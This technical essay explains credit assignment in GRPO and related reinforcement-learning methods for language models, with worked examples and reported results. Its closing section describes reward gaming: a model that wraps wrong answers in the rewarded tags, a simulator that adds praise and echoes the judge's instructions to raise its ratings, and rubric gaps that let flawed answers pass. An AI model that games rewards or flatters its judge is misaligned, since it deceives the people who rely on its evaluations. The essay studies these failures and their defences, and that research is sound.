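| Plan A, carried out correctly | 47 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Plan A, with an arithmetic slip | 46 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Plan B | 53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Plan B | 53 | 0 | −0.58 |

The second rollout has a sound plan, but GRPO penalises its plan tokens as much as plan B's. Mishra and colleagues call this a "fundamental credit assignment failure".

But GRPO sums the updates from all four rollouts. If the two copies of plan A match word for word, their tokens have the same gradients, and their advantages add to +1.15. The advantages of two identical copies of plan B add to −1.15. The net update makes the model more likely to write plan A and less likely to write plan B, as it should.

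### Shared openings as step scores

Sullivan and Koller (2026) turn this observation into a theorem in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution. They prove that GRPO with an outcome reward has the same objective as a version that scores steps, where a step is any stretch of text that several rollouts share from the beginning. The step's score is the average reward of those rollouts.

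In the example, plan A scores 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. Subtracting the group's mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives an advantage of +0.58 for each copy, or +1.15 for the two. Where the two rollouts part, the correct working keeps its +1.73 and the slip its −0.58. The proof assumes that the trainer pools all tokens in the group, as DAPO does, and makes one update per batch. (If each rollout is divided by its own length, two copies of a plan can have different weights.)

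The theorem regroups the terms of a sum, so the hidden step scores add no information to the outcome rewards. A score based on two rollouts is also a very rough estimate of how good a plan is.

Sullivan and Koller trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics problems to see how often rollouts overlap. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts had no shared opening, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had one. This is a weak test of overlap, because a group counts even if only two of its rollouts share just their first token. A model that tends to start with the same stock phrase will pass it almost every time.

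The share of each rollout's tokens that lie in an opening shared with other rollouts rose steeply as accuracy on held-out problems levelled off. So the step scores cover the most text late in training, when the model's attempts are more alike and offer less variety to learn from.

### The correction for common openings

Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in these hidden scores. Suppose three of six rollouts open with the same plan and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The plan's average is 0.33 and the group's is 0.42, so the plan's tokens get an advantage of −0.22, counted once for each of the three rollouts. The update makes the plan less likely, even though the best rollout in the group began with it. When a common opening has a positive advantage, this repeated counting pushes the model harder towards text it already writes often, which reduces exploration.

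Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share the opening up to that token. The plan above then gets −0.22 once, which is still negative. They acknowledge that λ-GRPO only lessens this half of the problem.

Neither effect is clearly a flaw. The plan leads to below-average results with the current model, so making it less likely raises the expected reward, at least in the short run. The multiplication also has a purpose. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the expected number of copies of a response is the group size times its probability, which is exactly the weighting that the gradient of the expected reward needs. λ-GRPO makes that gradient less accurate to increase exploration. This may be worthwhile, since the same paper found that, in a small controlled environment, GRPO amplified whichever correct response happened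 to come up most often, until one arbitrary response dominated.

Sullivan and Koller first tested λ-GRPO on a toy task in which GPT-2-small, a very small language model, had to make four left-or-right turns. One path earned a reward of 1, paths that began like it earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. Across six versions of the task, models trained with GRPO chose the best path in 0–40% of their attempts late in training, compared with 36–75% for λ-GRPO. In the version with the largest gap between the two methods, every other path that shared the best path's first turn earned −1. A model that turns at random averages −0.75 after that first turn and 0.7 after the other, so even an exact gradient would at first steer it away from the best path. The task therefore shows that following expected reward can be short-sighted, which is a separate problem from crediting the wrong tokens.

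On real mathematics, they trained the same Qwen model and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each with and without a KL penalty. λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on five benchmarks. Its largest lead in average accuracy was 7.4 points, for Qwen without the penalty, but plain GRPO had left that model 3.4 points worse than before training. With the penalty, λ-GRPO led by 3.5 points for Qwen and trailed by 0.2 for Llama. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each problem again has a large effect on the score. On average, λ-GRPO also reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps as GRPO. The correction looks promising for small models, but the evidence is limited.

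### The same plan in different words

Two rollouts are unlikely to share a whole plan exactly unless the model's outputs have very little variety left. If two rollouts that have matched so far have a 90% chance of choosing the same next token, they share nine tokens on average, and only about one pair in 200 shares a 50-token plan. PTA-GRPO avoids this problem by sampling several solutions from each plan.

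Suppose the two rollouts with plan A word it differently. One writes "subtract the multiples of 15" and the other "remove the numbers counted twice". The first wording gets +1.73 and the second −0.58, and the two no longer share a hidden step score.

Some of the effect can survive because both wordings depend on the same weights. To the extent that their gradients point the same way, the update still favours the idea behind both. If the gradients are perpendicular, the update promotes one wording and demotes the other. The theorem doesn't show which happens because it is based only on exact matches.

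Repetition is a more dependable safeguard. Over many groups, each wording sometimes precedes a right answer and sometimes a mistake, so the effects of chance average out. The average credit is right only if GRPO's credit is noisy but not biased.

### Noisy credit and biased credit

An estimate is noisy if individual samples scatter around the right value, and biased if their average is wrong. More rollouts reduce noise but don't remove bias.

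Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give a test that GRPO can use. The expected gradient is right if the credit for an action consists of an unbiased estimate of the reward that follows it, minus a baseline that depends only on what came before. The baseline does no harm because the probabilities of all possible next tokens $a$ add up to 1:

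$$\sum_a p_\theta(a)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a p_\theta(a)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

A bonus $b$ that every possible next token would receive can't favour any of them.

Suppose the model chooses plan A half the time and plan B otherwise. Plan A succeeds half the time and plan B never does, so the overall success rate is 0.25. If the credit is the reward minus 0.25, plan A gets +0.75 after a success and −0.25 after a failure, which averages to +0.25. Plan B always gets −0.25. Each plan's average credit therefore equals its success rate minus the overall rate.

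The average is right for filler words too. After plan A, a harmless "So" gets +0.25 on average, but so does any other harmless word the model could have written there, and these pushes cancel. Mishra and colleagues are correct that a single successful rollout reinforces its filler as much as its key step. Over many rollouts, only the tokens that affect the result gain or lose. (The credit reflects what the current model does with a plan, so a poor plan that the answer reliably repairs earns full credit.)

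Plan A's credit is noisy. Its standard deviation is 0.5, twice the size of the +0.25 signal. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts with plan A.

GRPO's actual formula differs from this simple credit in three ways. First, the group mean includes each rollout's own reward. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) proves that this only shrinks the expected gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its size, or 75% with four rollouts. Using the average of the *other* rollouts as the baseline removes this shrinkage.

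Dividing by the standard deviation breaks the proof, as Sakib notes, because the divisor depends on every reward in the group. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick's identity shows that the update points from the average wrong rollout towards the average right one. That direction is the same on average however many rollouts succeed, so the division changes only how much each question counts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size. With graded rewards, such as a score for the plan, the division can also change the expected direction.

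Dividing by each rollout's length can also change the direction of the update, because the length depends on what the model writes. Dividing by the total number of tokens across rollouts reduces this effect, and dividing by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does, removes it.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds a bias only in groups with both successes and failures, and states that the error averages zero over all groups. Its result therefore does not contradict the points above, though its title seems to. Suppose a model solves a question 10% of the time and is sampled in groups of eight. Before any division by the standard deviation, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.9 and gets 0.79 on average. A wrong answer should have −0.1. It gets −0.17 on average in mixed groups and zero in groups where every attempt fails, which comes to −0.0875 overall.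 Both overall averages are seven-eighths of the right value, the same harmless shrinkage that Sakib describes.

### The "multi-turn bias"

Mishra and colleagues make a second charge, that GRPO is inherently a method for single responses and becomes biased when a model acts over several turns. Let $r_h$ be the reward at turn $h$, $s_h$ the situation just before that turn, and $V(s_h)$ the reward the model can expect from there on. GRPO's advantage at turn $h$ then differs from the true one by

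$$\mathrm{Bias}_h=\sum_{h'=1}^{h-1}r_{h'}+V(s_h)-V(s_0)$$

The sum is reward the model has already collected and can no longer influence. The remaining difference arises because GRPO compares the result with the expectation at the start, $V(s_0)$, when it should use the expectation at turn $h$.

The formula is correct for the advantage, but every term in it is fixed before the model acts at turn $h$. By the test above, the whole expression is a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *SeeUPO* when future rewards are not discounted. Mishra and colleagues' own derivation includes the same identity about baselines.

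The same "bias" occurs within a single response when a plan precedes the answer. The expected reward is 0.25 at the start and 0.5 after plan A, so every answer token after plan A gets an extra 0.25 of advantage. Mishra and colleagues call GRPO exact for single responses only because they treat the whole response as one action.

Hu and colleagues show that the expected gradient becomes biased if the objective discounts later rewards, because GRPO then gives future rewards the wrong weights. The cancellation can also fail when a trainer makes several updates per batch, because it requires every possible next token to get the same extra push, and clipping cuts off the push for only some tokens. Hu and colleagues advise against using a group average for individual tokens in multi-turn tasks, partly because discounting is common there. PPO does better in their analysis, but their guarantee for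 it assumes a perfect *critic*, the second network that predicts the expected reward.

### Two main directions

Mishra and colleagues also measured the gradients themselves. They trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8 and three random seeds. Every 50 steps, they put each rollout's contribution to the gradient of selected layers into one row of a matrix, and calculated its effective rank,

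$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. An effective rank of 8 would mean eight equally strong directions. They found about 2 for every group size, and concluded that extra rollouts refine the update without adding new directions.

For groups of two, this was almost inevitable, since a matrix with two rows can't have a rank above 2. The evidence for the finding comes from the groups of four and eight, from one 4-billion-parameter model and one set of grade-school problems.

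The cause is also unclear. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the advantages adding up to zero could explain it. But multiplying a matrix's rows by non-zero numbers doesn't change its rank, whatever those numbers add up to, so eight independent rollouts could still give a rank of 8. Their other suggestion, that rollouts for the same question have similar gradients because they resemble one another, is more plausible. They didn't test a method with separate credit for each token, which would show whether uniform credit plays a role.

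Extra rollouts can still be useful when the rank is low. In the same experiment, models trained with larger groups still learned faster. Lower noise would explain this, because it improves an update even when the extra rollouts add no new direction.

### What the noise costs

A critic can give the plan its own credit. If it correctly predicted that plan A works half the time, its prediction would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 at the end of the plan, and the plan would get +0.25 whether or not a slip followed. If it wrongly predicted 0.2, the plan would get −0.05 every time, and more rollouts would not correct the sign. Relying on a critic's predictions, called bootstrapping, reduces noise but can introduce bias. A larger group can't give the plan separate credit. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that as the group grows, the error of GRPO's gradient approaches that of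 a method that uses the true expected reward. But the group's mean can only approach the expected reward for the *question*, so plan and answer still share one advantage.

If GRPO's main problem is noise, it should trail PPO when batches are small and catch up when they are large. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, using more than 1,200 training runs to compare GRPO with versions of PPO that bootstrapped to different degrees. They measured batch size in rollouts per update.

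| Model and task | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Best PPO leads by 1.9–2.7 points (4 and 16 rollouts) | GRPO ties or leads (1,024 and 4,096) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, multi-turn terminal tasks | PPO leads by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512) | All within 0.6 points (2,048) |

Noise would produce this pattern. In mathematics, GRPO also overtook the PPO version that bootstrapped most heavily, as one would expect if that version suffered from bias. But the terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to the reference solutions or the hidden tests, an advantage GRPO didn't have.

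Wei and colleagues measured gradients directly only in two simulated control tasks with very small networks. There, they approximated how closely an update follows the true gradient by

$$\text{expected cosine}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the cosine that would remain with unlimited rollouts. A cosine of 1 means exactly the right direction. Bias lowers $c$, and larger batches can't repair it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 with 5 actions per rollout to 4,032 with 200. With $c$ at 1 and 1,024 rollouts, the formula gives a cosine of 0.94 for the short task and 0.45 for the long one. At 200 actions, the two PPO versions with lighter bootstrapping still led GRPO at the largest batch, 65,536 rollouts. If language models behave similarly, longer plans and answers make a single score per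 rollout a noisier guide.

Training a critic also takes computing power. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 with about a quarter of the computation, an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. With 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched both versions of PPO and used 18–29% less computation.

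## Separate credit for the scaffold and the output

A critic is one way to give a plan its own credit. Another is to compare each plan with other plans, and each answer with other answers generated from the same plan.

### Two comparisons

In the earlier counting example, plan A's two rollouts have an average success of 0.5 and plan B's two have 0. The mean and standard deviation of those averages are both 0.25, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives plan A an advantage of +1 and plan B an advantage of −1. Each answer is compared only with the other answer to the same plan. Plan A's correct answer therefore gets +1 and its incorrect one gets −1, while plan B's answers each get 0 because both failed.

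| Rollout | GRPO, every token | Plan tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, carried out correctly | +1.73 | +1 | +1 |
| Plan A, with an arithmetic slip | −0.58 | +1 | −1 |
| Plan B | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |
| Plan B | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |

The slip no longer counts against the plan. But the comparison needs at least two answers generated from exactly the same plan, as in PTA-GRPO, so eight answers can cover at most four plans. Keeping eight plans would take sixteen answers.

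As with PTA-GRPO, much of the benefit comes from the sampling itself. Let $R_{i,k}$ be the reward of answer $k$ to plan $i$, $\bar R_i$ that plan's average and $\bar R$ the average of the whole group. Before any division by a standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is the sum of the two comparisons:

$$R_{i,k}-\bar R=(\bar R_i-\bar R)+(R_{i,k}-\bar R_i)$$

The last bracket sums to zero over the answers that share a plan, so removing it from the plan's tokens doesn't change their total update. The first bracket doesn't depend on which answer follows the plan, at least when there are many answers, so it acts as a baseline for the answer tokens and cancels on average. So when several answers share each plan, separating the credit mainly makes the answers' credit less noisy.

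*CANON*, the method in *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), avoids the extra sampling. It sorts a question's finished rollouts into two groups and gives each rollout a weighted sum of a between-group and a within-group advantage. The between-group part matters because comparing rollouts only within their groups doesn't show which group is better. *J4R* (2025), on training models as judges, gives an example in which a response with a reward of 1.0 gets an advantage of −1.73 in a group where the others received 1.5, and +1.73 in a group where the others received 0.

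### Finding places to compare

An agent that acts over many steps could in principle try several actions at every step, but each trial would need its own continuation to show how it turned out. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid this cost by looking for situations that have already recurred. Their method, GiGPO, runs eight rollouts of the same task and collects every action taken from an identical state, such as the same page of a shopping site. An action's advantage is

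$$A=A^{E}+\omega A^{S}$$

where $A^{E}$ is the usual advantage of the whole rollout. $A^{S}$ compares the reward that followed the action with the average for all actions from that state, and $\omega$ is 1.

GiGPO discounts later rewards, so an action gets less credit the longer the agent takes to succeed afterward. In one example, an agent on a results page opens the second item, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. Another agent clicks to the next page and fails. The first item gets the highest score, the second item a lower one and the next page the lowest. Without discounting, the wrong item would score as high as the right one, because both choices belong to a successful rollout.

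Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), with three training runs per setting. The table shows success rates (%) for the version that divides by the standard deviation.

| Model | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 72.8 | 86.7 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.6 | 90.8 | 66.1 | 72.8 |

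GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training step. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the step-level groups contained at least two actions. If no state recurs, $A^{S}$ is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. This seriously limits GiGPO for written plans, where the state is all the text so far and exact matches are rare.

*APPO* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) creates the comparisons by branching. For a budget of 16 rollouts, it first generates four in full, then picks three tokens in each and generates a new continuation from each one. In general, $N$ initial rollouts with $B$ branches each use a budget of $(B+1)N$.

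A token's branching score is the product of two standardised quantities. One is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about the token. The other is a "future value", which is high when training has made the text after the token more likely. Entropy alone often picks out rare words, such as the names of months, that have little effect on the result. (The product has a quirk of its own, since it is also positive when both quantities are below average.)

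The branches come from a slightly newer policy than the initial rollouts, so APPO normalises rewards separately in the two sets. It then multiplies a rollout's advantage at each token by $1+bF$, where $F$ is the token's future value, clipped to a narrow range around 1, and $b$ is a constant. APPO doesn't train on the branches directly. In the published formula, they affect only the averages it compares a rollout with, and $F$ is the only part that varies from token to token. So, unlike in the nested comparison, a plan's tokens don't directly receive the average success of the branches that continue from them.

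APPO averaged 62.2% on ten mathematics and question-answering benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 56.5% for GRPO and 57.1% for GiGPO. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, APPO averaged 57.4%, GRPO 51.1% and GiGPO 53.2%. GiGPO's lead over GRPO is much smaller on these benchmarks than on household tasks, perhaps because exact states recur less often.

On the five question-answering benchmarks, choosing branch points by entropy alone lowered the Qwen model's average from 58.1% to 56.3%, while removing $F$ from the advantage lowered it to 54.7%. How the budget was split between initial rollouts and branches mattered less, unless very few rollouts started from scratch. Eight initial rollouts with one branch each reached 57.9%, and two with seven branches each reached 56.1%.

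### Scoring each section

Some scaffolds contain statements that a program can check. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, trained Qwen2.5-VL models to answer questions about the positions of objects in a photograph. The model first lists the objects with a bounding box and a depth for each, then analyses the scene, then answers. Known boxes and estimated depths provide a score for the list. For the analysis, the original model reads the question and the reasoning without the image, and the analysis earns 1 if that model reaches the right answer. (Reasoning that simply states the answer could pass this test.)

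SCOUT normalises each reward within the group. If $z$ denotes a normalised reward, the advantages for the three sections are

$$A_{\text{answer}}=z_{\text{correct}}+z_{\text{format}}$$

$$A_{\text{scene}}=0.3\,(z_{\text{box}}+z_{\text{depth}})+0.7\,A_{\text{answer}}$$

$$A_{\text{analysis}}=0.3\,z_{\text{consistency}}+0.7\,A_{\text{answer}}$$

Each advantage applies only to the tokens in its own section. If an accurate scene description is followed by a wrong answer, training therefore penalizes the description less than the answer, and can even reinforce the description if its local scores are high enough.

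The full method averaged 67.94% on six benchmarks with the 3-billion-parameter model. Using a single advantage for the whole response lowered the average to 65.24%, about the same as the 65.15% reached without the box, depth and consistency rewards. This suggests that the extra rewards helped only when they applied to the right section. However, more than half of the 2.7-point gain from separate credit comes from six more correct answers on one small benchmark and nine more on another. The reported scores also come from the best of several checkpoints in each run, which makes small differences less reliable.

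Without the local reward for the scene section, its boxes and depths stopped improving, but average accuracy was still 65.73%, so answers can evidently improve without a more accurate scaffold.

### Dividing up one advantage

Most plans have no reference answers for their individual steps. A judge can still identify which steps helped, and a trainer can use that judgment to divide a rollout's single advantage among them.

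Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, do this for agents that complete tasks by writing code for simulated apps. GPT-5.4 writes a rubric for each task, marks every rollout against it, and cites the steps responsible for each pass or fail. The quality of step $j$, $Q_j$, is the share of the criteria citing it that passed. In a rollout with advantage $A$, the step's tokens each get

$$a_j=A\cdot\frac{N w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_j=\begin{cases}Q_j & \text{if } A\ge 0\\ 1-Q_j & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

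where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all steps together. The advantages still add up to $AN$, as they would in GRPO.

The rollout with plan A and the arithmetic slip might have 40 tokens in the plan and 60 in the answer. If the judge passes the plan and fails the arithmetic, the weights are 0 for the plan and 1 for the answer. The plan then gets 0 instead of −0.58, and each answer token gets −0.97. The formula can avoid penalizing a good plan in a failed rollout but can't reward it, whereas the nested comparison gave this plan +1.

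Dividing by $n_j$ stops a step from gaining influence by being long, but it also concentrates credit on short steps. If a 20-token plan and a 980-token answer have equal weights, each plan token gets 25 times the rollout's advantage. A wrong verdict on a short plan could do a lot of harm to training.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model than most of these experiments used, on 90 tasks from the AppWorld benchmark. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed. The last column counts only tasks that the model completed in all three attempts.

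| Rubric | Step credit | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks | Challenge tasks, all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 81.1 | 60.5 | 45.6 |
| Fixed | Yes | 81.9 | 59.4 | 41.9 |
| Written for each task | No | 82.1 | 59.3 | 42.5 |
| Written for each task | Yes | 85.3 | 61.5 | 43.9 |

Step credit helped most on normal tasks with task-specific rubrics. With the fixed rubric, it lowered the strictest challenge score by 3.7 points, perhaps because general criteria rarely apply to a particular step. The simplest version, with neither step credit nor task-specific rubrics, scored highest on that measure. Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, and they acknowledge that better task performance doesn't prove that the credit went to the right steps.

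Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that point more directly in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*. Their method, RECAP, estimates how much later reasoning depends on a step. For each step, Claude Haiku 4.5 marks which earlier steps it requires, which only give it context and which it repeats. The final answer starts with a responsibility of 1, which passes backwards along these links. A required step gets a larger share than one that only gave context, and a restatement passes nothing back.

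A wrong step can also support everything after it, so RECAP adds a second measure, $\Delta_j$. This is the change in the average log-probability that the model gives the correct answer's tokens once it has written step $j$. If $r_j$ is the step's responsibility, its advantage is

$$A_j=\big[(1-\beta)+\beta w_j\big]A,\qquad w_j\propto r_j\,e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(A)\,\Delta_j}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the influence of $\Delta_j$, which RECAP clips, and the weights $w_j$ average 1 over the rollout's tokens. In a successful rollout, steps that made the right answer more likely get more credit. In a failed one, they get less blame. With $\beta$ at 0.3, though, every step keeps at least 70% of the original advantage. A sound plan in a failed rollout may even get more blame than under GRPO if many later steps depend on it.

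In the test, the team shuffled the responsibility scores among the steps of each rollout, which kept the same spread of scores but stopped them from matching the reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a combination of four mathematics benchmarks fell from 81.9% with the original scores to 79.1% with shuffled scores, and was 78.5% with random scores. This drop is better evidence that credit has to reach the right steps than an overall gain would be.

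The same test undermines part of RECAP's explanation for its shorter answers. The full method averaged 352 tokens per response, compared with 340 for the shuffled version and 343 for the random version. Correctly identifying redundant steps seems to have improved accuracy, but responses also became shorter without it.

### A draft, its execution and a correction

A program can serve as a scaffold for a better one. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reproduce images in TikZ, a language for drawing figures with code.

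1. The model sees a target image and writes a draft program.
2. A compiler runs the draft. If it produces a picture, the draft's score $S_0$ is the picture's similarity to the target. If it fails, $S_0$ is 0.
3. The same model reads the target, its draft and either the picture or a short failure message, then writes a corrected program.
4. The compiler runs the correction, which gets a score $S_1$ in the same way.

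The draft earns the final score and the correction earns the improvement:

$$G_{\text{draft}}=S_1,\qquad G_{\text{correction}}=S_1-S_0$$

Each image has eight of these sequences, each with its own draft. Training subtracts the group's mean from each kind of reward separately, multiplies the result by 10, and applies it only to the tokens of the part being rewarded, either the draft or the correction. Rewarding the draft for improvement too would be a mistake, because for any given final score, a worse draft would receive a higher reward.

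Both runs started from a model that had already had supervised training and 125 iterations of ordinary GRPO on 1,000 images. The control continued GRPO on the same images, without corrections. After 100 more iterations, 92.70% of the new method's *drafts* rendered successfully on 945 held-out images, compared with 88.25% of the control's programs. The difference is 42 images, and it doesn't require a second call to the model.

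That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate credit, or even of practising corrections. The new method made 16 weight updates per iteration, while the control made one at the same learning rate, and the new method also generated twice as many programs. The extra training could explain some or all of the gain.

The model did get somewhat better at correcting drafts. Among pictures where both the draft and the corrected program rendered, the share that corrections noticeably improved rose from 12% at the start to 47% after 125 iterations. Weak drafts benefited most, while strong ones often got worse. On the 945 test images, corrections repaired 14 of the 69 drafts that had failed and broke 13 that had worked. Keeping whichever program scored better raised the success rate to 94.18%.

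### Why two variants collapsed

Tian and colleagues also trained each combination of two rewards for the draft and two for the correction, once each.

| Draft earns | Correction earns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | Improvement | Completed all 125 iterations |
| Its own score | Improvement | Corrections became extremely long from iteration 82 |
| Final score | Final score | Every program failed from iteration 26 |
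| Its own score | Final score | Every program failed from iteration 26 |

Suppose one correction turns a draft scoring 0.8 into a program scoring 0.7, and another improves a draft from 0.1 to 0.4. If these were the whole group, rewarding the final score would give the harmful correction an advantage of +1.5 and the useful one −1.5. Rewarding improvement would give the harmful correction −2 and the useful one +2. Switching from improvement to the final score would have reversed the sign of the correction's advantage in 37.2% of 8,000 sequences from the successful run.

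Those reversals don't mean that the final score is a biased reward. The draft's score is fixed before the correction begins, so subtracting it is another baseline that leaves the expected gradient of the first update unchanged. But the final score is probably much noisier than the difference. Early in training, most corrections barely changed the picture, so the final score would mostly have rewarded them for the quality of their drafts.

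In the variant that rewarded the draft with its own score and the correction with the final score, the failure began when the average correction grew from 1,313 tokens at iteration 25 to 7,041 at iteration 26. By then, 86% of corrections had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, and none ended the document properly. All 64 drafts and all 64 corrections failed to compile and scored 0. Because all the rewards were equal and there was no KL penalty, the gradient was zero and training could not recover.

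Several details of the training may have made such a failure easier. The loss left out any program that reached the length limit, so the longest failures never received a direct penalty. The clip was also inactive, because the code recalculated the old probabilities just before each update. This kept the ratio at 1 even though the policy had changed since it generated the programs.

The two variants that failed at iteration 26 share the correction's reward, so that reward is a plausible cause. But each variant was run only once, so the result could be due to chance, and the failure at iteration 82 shows that rewarding improvement doesn't guarantee stability. The team limits its claims to one 8-billion-parameter model, one kind of program and a small training set, and describes the instability as specific to its similarity score.

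### When separate credit misleads

Splitting a group leaves fewer rollouts for each comparison. Suppose two plans each work half the time, and a trainer samples two answers to each. Their average successes will differ by luck in 62.5% of groups, and dividing by the standard deviation then gives one plan +1 and the other −1. With four answers to each plan, this happens in 73% of groups, because exact ties are rarer and the division turns any difference between two plans into ±1. These errors cancel over many questions. Sampling more answers would make them smaller if the trainer didn't divide by the standard deviation.

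Even eight attempts can give a poor estimate of a success rate. Yang and colleagues took 50 MATH problems that Qwen3-4B-Base had solved exactly once in eight attempts, and sampled 128 attempts at each. Over those 128 attempts, the model's success rate was below one in eight on 24 of the problems and at least one in eight on the other 26.

More samples don't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time. Gandhi and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B grade its own rollouts with a single call and no reasoning. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. In DRACO's formula, such leniency credits bad steps in successful rollouts and doesn't penalize them in failed ones. Training with a stricter self-judge, which reasoned first and counted a criterion as met only if it passed it three times, produced a model that completed 81.1% of normal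 tasks, compared with 85.3% when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

A local reward can also be accurate but still favour the wrong scaffold. In SCOUT, raising the weight of the local rewards from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.7 lowered average accuracy from 67.94% to 66.79% and then 66.18%. Accuracy was highest at 0.3, where most of the credit still depended on the answer.

The TikZ experiment offers a weaker example, from 150 development images. After 50 iterations, 90.00% of drafts rewarded for their own score rendered, compared with 89.33% of drafts rewarded for the final score. But corrections raised similarity by an average of only 0.0002 for the first group, compared with 0.0098 for the second. A draft can look better and still be a worse starting point for a correction. The difference may not last, since by iteration 100 the average correction in the successful run also made the picture slightly worse.

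## How rewards for the scaffold are gamed

A scaffold's usefulness is hard to measure, so most scaffold rewards are based on something easier to grade, such as tags, a judge's rating or a program's success. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the reward, so if a shortcut raises it more easily than a helpful scaffold does, training favours the shortcut. This can happen without the model intending to cheat, as long as the shortcut happens to raise the reward in a few rollouts.

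### Tags around a wrong answer

A format reward is meant to make a response easy to split into reasoning and answer, but it measures only whether the tags are there. A small open experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, rewarding it only for putting a final answer inside tags. The share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy had happened by step 20 of 100, when format compliance was 0.968 and accuracy was 0.060.

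The reward was higher for a tagged wrong answer than for an untagged right one. Once every rollout had the tags, every advantage was zero, so training could no longer restore the lost accuracy.

Rewarding accuracy as well as format prevented this. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. These are single runs of a very small model, so only the large changes are informative.

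An answer check can also reward formatting without anyone noticing. In another run, a response earned 1 only if the right answer appeared inside the tags. The score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, mostly because the model used the tags more often. The share of responses with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, while the share of tagged responses with the right answer rose only from about 24% to 30%. When the last number in each response was counted as its answer, tagged or not, arithmetic accuracy was 0.265 before training and 0.282 after.

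### Telling the judge that the work is good

A judge model can assess qualities that a simple program can't, but the text it grades can sway it. The Qwen Team observed this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to simulate software environments. Each model reads an agent's action, such as a terminal command, reasons about it, and predicts what the environment would return. A judge rates the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

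During training, the model began adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the rating without making the simulation more accurate. The praise appeared in the output, but a judged plan could be gamed in the same way.

The team responded in three ways. A program extracts the prediction so that the judge never sees the reasoning, and praise in the reasoning can't raise the reward. The judge's instructions require an exact match for content that has only one right value. For some of the data, a rule-based verifier checks the prediction and returns 0 or 1.

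Flattery can't change the verifier's result. However, the team combined the judge's score and the verifier's at 9:1, both on a scale that goes up to 25. If those are weights within a single reward, passing the verifier's check adds 2.5 points, and each extra point from the judge on one of its five dimensions adds 0.9. A phrase that gained a point on three dimensions would add 2.7, more than passing the check. The verifier also covers only examples that have verifier code. For the rest, the defence against gaming depends on the judge and what it is shown.

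### Repairing the rubric before training

Even a judge that isn't swayed by flattery may apply a poor rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that a language model writes for each request, where the reward is the share of criteria a response meets. In one example, the request concerns the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In another, the rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct one contains, so a wrong definition passes.

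Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before any training takes place.

1. An attacker model writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A verifier grades the response. If it gets full marks, a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the quality.
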